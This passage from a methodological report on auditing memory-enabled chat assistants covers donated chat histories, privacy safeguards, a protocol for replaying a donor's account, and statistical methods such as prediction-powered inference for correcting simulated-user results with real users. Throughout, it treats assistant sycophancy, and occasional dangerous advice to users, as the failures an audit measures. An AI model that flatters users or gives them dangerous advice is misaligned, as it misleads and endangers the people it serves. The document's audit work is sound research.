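The two collections also differ among heavy users. In a newer release of WildChat with 2.6 million users, only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum for donors. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 of them with their donors. The WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation over 333 days of activity, while the donors averaged 6.0 over 714 days. A few hundred donors would therefore be more useful than millions of WildChat users to an auditor who needs a long history.

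Donors are not typical either. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 donors through Prolific in five countries and paid them $5 for their conversations, plus small amounts for other files. Of these donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older.

### Privacy and replayed histories

A long chat history can identify someone even without names and account numbers. A colleague may recognize a person from a job title, a small town and a rare illness, and each further conversation adds details. An assistant's saved memories gather these details in one place. Among the donors with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' study, 91% had memories containing personal data, and 54% had memories containing data in the GDPR's especially sensitive categories. The chats also describe partners, children and coworkers who never gave consent.

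The research teams limited the risk in different ways. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and published only totals. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file with profile details. They keep the chats on secure servers, share them with no one and will delete them within three years of the project's end. WildChat's publishers can't make the same promises, because other people already have copies.

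Stronger privacy protection can remove the personal details that a test of personalization needs. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites messages so an assistant can't attribute sensitive facts to the user. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. By the researchers' measure, more than 94% of the rewritten messages prevented the attribution while keeping the request. This helps users who want privacy, but if an auditor rewrote a donor's history this way, the assistant would have little left to remember about the donor.

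Replaying a donor's chat history on a commercial product adds another risk, because the auditor sends the donor's words to the company again under a new account. Donors who agreed to share their chats for analysis may not have agreed to that.

### Copying a consenting person's account

No published study has built a test account from a donor's records and compared it with the donor's own account. One way to do it would be as follows:

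1. The donor downloads an export, removes any conversations they don't want copied, and consents specifically to the replay. The researchers replace other people's names with invented ones, always using the same replacement for the same person.
2. The donor copies out their custom instructions and memory summary and lists their subscription, country and connected apps. The researchers give the new account the same settings.
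3. If the product can import a chat history, the researchers import it. Otherwise they send the donor's messages in the original order, spread over several weeks.
4. The donor compares the new account's memory summary with their own and marks what is missing, wrong or added.
5. For the next week, the donor passes on the opening message of each new conversation they are willing to share, along with the reply. The researchers send the same message that day to the copied account, a blank account and an account with another donor's history.
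6. The donor reads the copied account's reply and writes what they would have said next.
7. The researchers delete the accounts and, by the agreed date, the records.

Using new messages in step 5 has two advantages. They are questions the donor really wanted to ask, unlike the prepared prompts that participants pasted into their accounts for Wang and colleagues. They are also new to both accounts, whereas the memory of the donor's account would already include anything from the export.

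Let *D*(*a*, *b*) be the average difference between the answers of accounts *a* and *b*, for example the share of recommended items that don't match. The donor can ask for some replies a second time, which gives *D*(donor, donor), the difference due to chance. The copy's fidelity is then

[*D*(blank, donor) − *D*(copy, donor)] / [*D*(blank, donor) − *D*(donor, donor)]

A score of 1 means the copy's answers are as close to the donor's as a repeated reply would be, and 0 means the copy is no better than a blank account. If the differences are 50% for the blank account, 29% for the copy and 20% for a repeated reply, the fidelity is (50 − 29)/(50 − 20), or 0.7. If the account with another donor's history scores 0.6 by the same formula, most of the copy's apparent success comes from having any personal history, not the donor's in particular.

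Several steps rest on untested assumptions. The most serious is the assumption in step 3 that an imported history produces the same memories as one that built up over months. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it does. Resending the messages has the restaurant problem in every conversation longer than one exchange, and the assistant's new replies may lead it to save things that have nothing to do with the donor.

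An auditor could skip the history and write the memories directly, but ChatGPT's exports no longer include them. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's older memory system, and the models' output was roughly 60% similar to the real entries. That score measures similarity in meaning, not the share of memories that are correct. It also covers only messages after which ChatGPT had saved something, so it doesn't show whether the models would save nothing when they should.

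The effect of changing names is also unknown. An invented name may suggest a different ethnicity or country, and the assistant might respond to that. Researchers could test this by replaying conversations with both the original and invented names, using donors who agree to it.

Step 6 adds only one turn, which the donor writes as a research participant looking at someone else's screen. To continue the conversation, the auditor would need a model to simulate the donor. The simulated donor would start from the real donor's history, but its behavior policy would again be a guess, and each of its messages would add something to the copied account's memory that the real donor never wrote.

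## Correcting simulated results with a sample of real users

An auditor may be able to run thousands of simulated users but recruit only a hundred real ones. A hundred people give an imprecise estimate by themselves, but they can show how far off the simulated users are. Under some conditions, the auditor can combine results from the two groups into an estimate that is better than either group gives alone.

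### Repeating a question

Assistants answer partly at random, so two users can get different answers even if memory has no effect. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant one question from each of many accounts, and 40% of the answers are sycophantic. Every user might have the same 40% chance of a sycophantic answer, or 40% of users might get one every time and the rest never. The auditor can't tell these cases apart with one answer per account, although the second is much worse for the people affected.

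Repeating the question on each account can. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | user]) + E[Var(*Y* | user)]

The variance in results comes from differences between users' average rates and from randomness in the answers each user gets. If half of the users have a 60% chance of a sycophantic answer and half have a 20% chance, the total variance is 0.24. Differences between users account for only 0.04 of that, or one sixth, and randomness accounts for the other 0.20.

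Two answers per account are enough to estimate the split, because the random part equals half the share of accounts whose two answers differ. Here the answers would differ for 40% of accounts, so the random part would be 0.20. The 800-user comparison by Wang and colleagues can't provide this figure because each participant asked each question once.

The second answer must not depend on the first. If the assistant remembers its first answer, it may repeat it, and the auditor will underestimate the randomness. A temporary chat adds nothing to memory, but the auditor has to check that the product still uses existing memories there. If it doesn't, participants can delete each chat, and anything the assistant saved from it, before they ask again.

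When estimating an average, adding new people reduces the error more than asking the same people again. In the example, 100 people who each ask once give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The error falls to 2.8 points if those 100 people each ask five times, and to 2.2 points if 500 people each ask once. Repeats are therefore a cheap way to reduce the error when recruitment is the main expense.

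### Memory on, memory off and a placebo

Accounts also differ in location, subscription and connected apps, so a difference between users is not necessarily an effect of memory. A within-person experiment can isolate that effect. Each consenting user asks the same question, in a new chat each time, under three conditions:

- with the user's own memory switched on;
- with memory switched off;
- with a placebo, which is another person's profile of similar length under the same heading.

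The difference between the first two conditions measures the total effect of memory, and the placebo shows how much of that effect depends on the information being about this user. The auditor randomly assigns equal numbers of people to each of the six possible orders of the three conditions.

*Not Forgotten* (2026), a study of a robot head with a memory for personal facts, used a simpler version. Participants supplied information about themselves, which the researchers loaded into the robot's memory. Each person then watched videos of the robot with and without that memory, in random order. Without a placebo, the study can't separate the effect of a person's own facts from the effect of any personal facts. With memory off, the software also waited five seconds for a response before continuing. In a live test, participants could infer which condition they were in from a delay like that.

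Placebos like those Bhattacharjee and colleagues put into their prompts are harder to use with a commercial product. Participants usually can't swap someone else's profile into their own account, so the placebo may need a second account, which differs from the first in age and perhaps in features. Pasting consenting users' profiles into API prompts gives an auditor full control but no longer tests the product.

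Randomizing the order spreads the influence of one answer on the next evenly across the conditions, but does not remove it. The auditor can check for this influence by analyzing only each person's first answer, which nothing earlier in the experiment could have affected.

Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between users, which helps more when those differences are larger. If memory changes everyone's rate by the same amount, this cuts the variance of the comparison in the example above by only a sixth when each person asks once per condition, and by half when each asks five times. This design also needs only a third as many people as one that assigns a separate group to each condition.

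### Adding back the error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few expensive measurements, as in research on protein structure. In an audit, simulated users supply the predictions and real users the measurements. The method has four steps:

1. The auditor runs *N* simulated users and records each result, *f*.
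2. The auditor recruits *n* real users and records each result, *Y*.
3. The auditor builds a simulated twin of each real user, without using that person's result, and runs it exactly like the other simulated users.
4. The auditor adds the average difference between real users and their twins to the simulated average.

Written out, the corrected estimate is

mean of *f* over the *N* simulated users + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* real users

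Suppose 2,000 simulated users get sycophantic answers 30% of the time. In a sample of 100 real users, the rate is 42%, but for simulated twins of those same users it is 33%. The simulation underestimates the rate in this sample by 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30 + 9, or 39%.

The standard error of this estimate is

√[Var(*Y* − *f*) / *n* + Var(*f*) / *N*]

The second term is tiny with 2,000 simulated users. The first depends on the correlation between people and their twins. When the correlation is low, errors vary more from person to person, so the average error is harder to estimate from a sample of 100. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is about 4.4 points, slightly better than the 4.9 points from the real users alone. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 5.8 points, so the auditor would have done better to use only the real users. In this example, the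 simulated users help only if the correlation exceeds about 0.5.

The simulated users alone would give a standard error of only 1 point and a 95% interval from 28% to 32%. That interval measures chance variation among simulated users but doesn't account for how they differ from real users.

### Choosing how much weight to give the simulation

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed the problem of weak predictions by giving them an adjustable weight, λ:

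mean of *Y* + λ (mean of *f* over simulated users − mean of *f* over twins)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The best value for an average is

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / [Var(*f*) (1 + *n*/*N*)]

If ρ is the correlation between people and twins, this weight reduces the variance, compared with using the real users alone, by a fraction

ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

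With a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 0.36/1.05, or 34%. The 100 real users are therefore as informative as 100/(1 − 0.34), or about 152, real users alone. The best weight is also about 0.6, so the estimate becomes 42 + 0.6 × (30 − 33), or 40.2%. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation | Twins whose result matches their person's | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | What 100 people are worth |
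|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 5.8 | 4.7 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 81% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 256 |

Twins that match their person two-thirds of the time add only as much information as nine more real users would. Adding more simulated users also helps little. At a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited number of them would raise the effective sample size of the 100 real users from 152 to 156.

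Randomness in the assistant's answers also limits the correlation. In the earlier example, a sixth of the variation came from differences between users. Even a perfect twin, with the same history and memories as its person, would get its own random answer, so the correlation would be only 1/6, or 0.17. Running every simulated user and twin many times and using its average rate would raise the correlation, but only to √(1/6), or 0.41, at most. The 100 real users would then give no more precision than 119 real users without simulation. An auditor can therefore find out whether twins are worth building by repeating the question in a small pilot.

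### Measured gains

Nobody appears to have used this method to audit an assistant with memory. Wang and colleagues suggest using their field data to calibrate sock puppets. The data can show a puppet's average error, but not the correlation between person and twin, because those puppets were not twins of the participants.

In research on surveys and experiments, adding model predictions to human data has produced small gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The predictions were worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. Another study gained up to 14% on two social surveys. Hullman and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the fact that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions.

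Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 12 behavioral experiments, the median correlation between people and twins within the same experimental condition was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%. Making up for a 10% shortfall in a study's planned number of participants would take a correlation of about 0.32, so these twins could not have done it.

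Some of the same twins reproduced people's average reaction but did not predict who would react more strongly. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. Similarly, the twins in PRISM-X ranked assistants as people did overall, but they agreed with their human counterparts only 56% of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 if each side of a pair wins equally often.

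Wang, Hunt and colleagues then tested the twins on a topic that should have suited them, what Democrats and Republicans think the other party believes about them. The newest GPT model reached an average correlation of 0.22, and no model could reduce the variance by more than 6.9%. Tuning λ is guaranteed to do no harm in large samples from one population. When the researchers had to estimate λ from a limited number of human answers and apply the correction to a different group of people, the predictions often made the estimate less precise.

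Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated the participants of two COVID-19 vaccination trials. In Sweden, the best predictions made a sample of 1,657 people as informative as a sample with about 250 more, a gain of 15%. This is the largest recent gain, but an ordinary regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment. Replacing each predicted probability with a simulated yes or no reduced the average gain from models trained on a pilot sample from 10% to 2%.

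In Ghana, where the trial assigned whole villages to treatments, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Spreading the same number of measured participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%. An auditor with a fixed budget might likewise benefit more from recruiting a more varied group of real users than from improving the simulator.

Other findings are more favorable. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from a human sample in which some groups were overrepresented. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the tuned estimator to model evaluation, using automatic quality scores instead of simulated people. This may suit audits better, because a grader that reads the actual answer has more information than a twin that has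 to predict it.

### What the correction assumes

The twins and the other simulated users have to come from the same population. In the worked example, the rate was 33% for the 100 twins and 30% for the other 2,000 simulated users, a gap that could easily be chance with so few twins. But if the auditor built the twins from real chat histories and the other users from invented ones, the gap might be real. Recruiting more people would not remove the resulting error.

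The auditor also has to finalize the simulator before looking at the real users' results. Someone who adjusts the prompt until the twins match those 100 people will underestimate the error for everyone else. Batistoni and colleagues avoided this by training their models on one part of each trial and calculating the correction from another.

The real users have to represent the people the claim is about. A correction learned from American students may be wrong for pensioners in Kenya, though it can still be better than none. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models predict survey answers in 12 countries. When he measured their average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five, the error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. As a check, he instead subtracted the errors measured on unrelated questions,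 and the error rose to 24.6.

Zerhoudi's results also show why a second simulator can't replace real users. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so an auditor could not have detected those shared errors by checking whether the models agreed.

Finally, the auditor has to measure the outcome in the same way for everyone. If the real users are on the consumer app while the twins and the simulated users all go through the API, the 9-point correction will include the difference between app and API, so this mismatch is less serious than an error in grading the replies real users receive. The method treats those grades as the truth. If a grader overlooks sycophancy in replies to short, untidy messages, which real people write more often, the corrected estimate will be too low.

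### Rare harms and people who say no

If an assistant gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, a sample of 100 people has a 90% chance of containing no such case. If their simulated twins have none either, the correction is zero and appears exact, so the formula puts a narrow interval around the simulated rate. Yet finding no cases among 100 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is 30 times the actual rate in this example.

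Having only a few people with an outcome in the sample is not much better than having none. In one group of the Ghanaian trial, only 3 of the 81 people in the sample were vaccinated. Batistoni and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling villages from their data. In 37% to 40% of these resamples, everyone in at least one group had the same outcome, so the standard regression could not produce an estimate.

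An auditor can recruit more of the people whose simulated twins received dangerous advice and then give each of them less weight in the average. This works only if the twins correctly identify who is likely to receive such advice, and it can't find a harm that the simulation never produces. It also raises an ethical problem, because researchers should not knowingly expose vulnerable people to bad advice to count how often it occurs.

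People who refuse to take part cause a different error, which does not shrink as the sample grows. Jain and colleagues screened more than 500 students and invited 80. Fifty consented, and 38 remained in the analysis after withdrawals, missing surveys and failed attention checks. If an audit lost people at that rate and found sycophantic answers for 42% of those who remained, the share among everyone invited could be from 20% to 72%. Simulating the missing people does not narrow this range, because the correction is estimated only from those who took part.

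*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in ratings of AI systems. People may decline to rate disturbing content, and the raters may differ from the system's eventual users. When the researchers tested PPI++ under these conditions, its intervals often missed the true average. Their alternative combines a model that predicts ratings with one that gives more weight to underrepresented kinds of people and content. The result is valid if either model is good enough.

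Both models rely on recorded characteristics such as age and location. The method assumes that participants and refusers with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings, which is hard to believe in an audit of memory. Someone may refuse because the assistant has stored details of an illness or an affair. Those details may also change the assistant's answers, and the auditor can't adjust for them without seeing them.

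### What an audit should report

A reader who wants to judge an audit needs the following:

- The claim, including the users, product, model version and dates it covers, and whether it is about how often a failure happens or only that it can happen.
- Where the histories came from, which rule or model chose each action, and how many accounts the company blocked in each condition.
- How many real people the auditor invited, how many agreed and how many finished, with whatever the auditor knows about the rest.
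- The results for simulated users, real users and twins before any correction. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behavior, task outcomes and users' ratings separately as well as in a single index, and for longer conversations the calibration error belongs here too.
- The correlation between people and twins with its uncertainty, the weight given to the simulation, and the standard error from the real users alone. A simple regression on the same information would show whether the language model added anything.
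- How much answers varied when the same account repeated a question, and what happened with the placebo.
- How often the grader agreed with human judges, separately for real and simulated conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 answers, but a single figure like that could hide a grader that is less accurate on real conversations.

The auditor should also state in advance how large an error would be acceptable. Zerhoudi compares the confidence interval for the error with a preset margin. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the human data support the simulated estimate. If the whole interval lies outside, the data contradict the estimate. If the interval lies only partly within the margin, the question is unresolved. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the survey data supported 20% of the simulated differences between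 countries, contradicted 32% and left 48% unresolved.

In the worked example, the twins fell 9 points short of the real users. With a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval for that shortfall is about 0.5 to 17.5 points. If the auditor had set a margin of 5 points, the verdict on the simulated users would be "unresolved", even though the audit included 2,000 of them.
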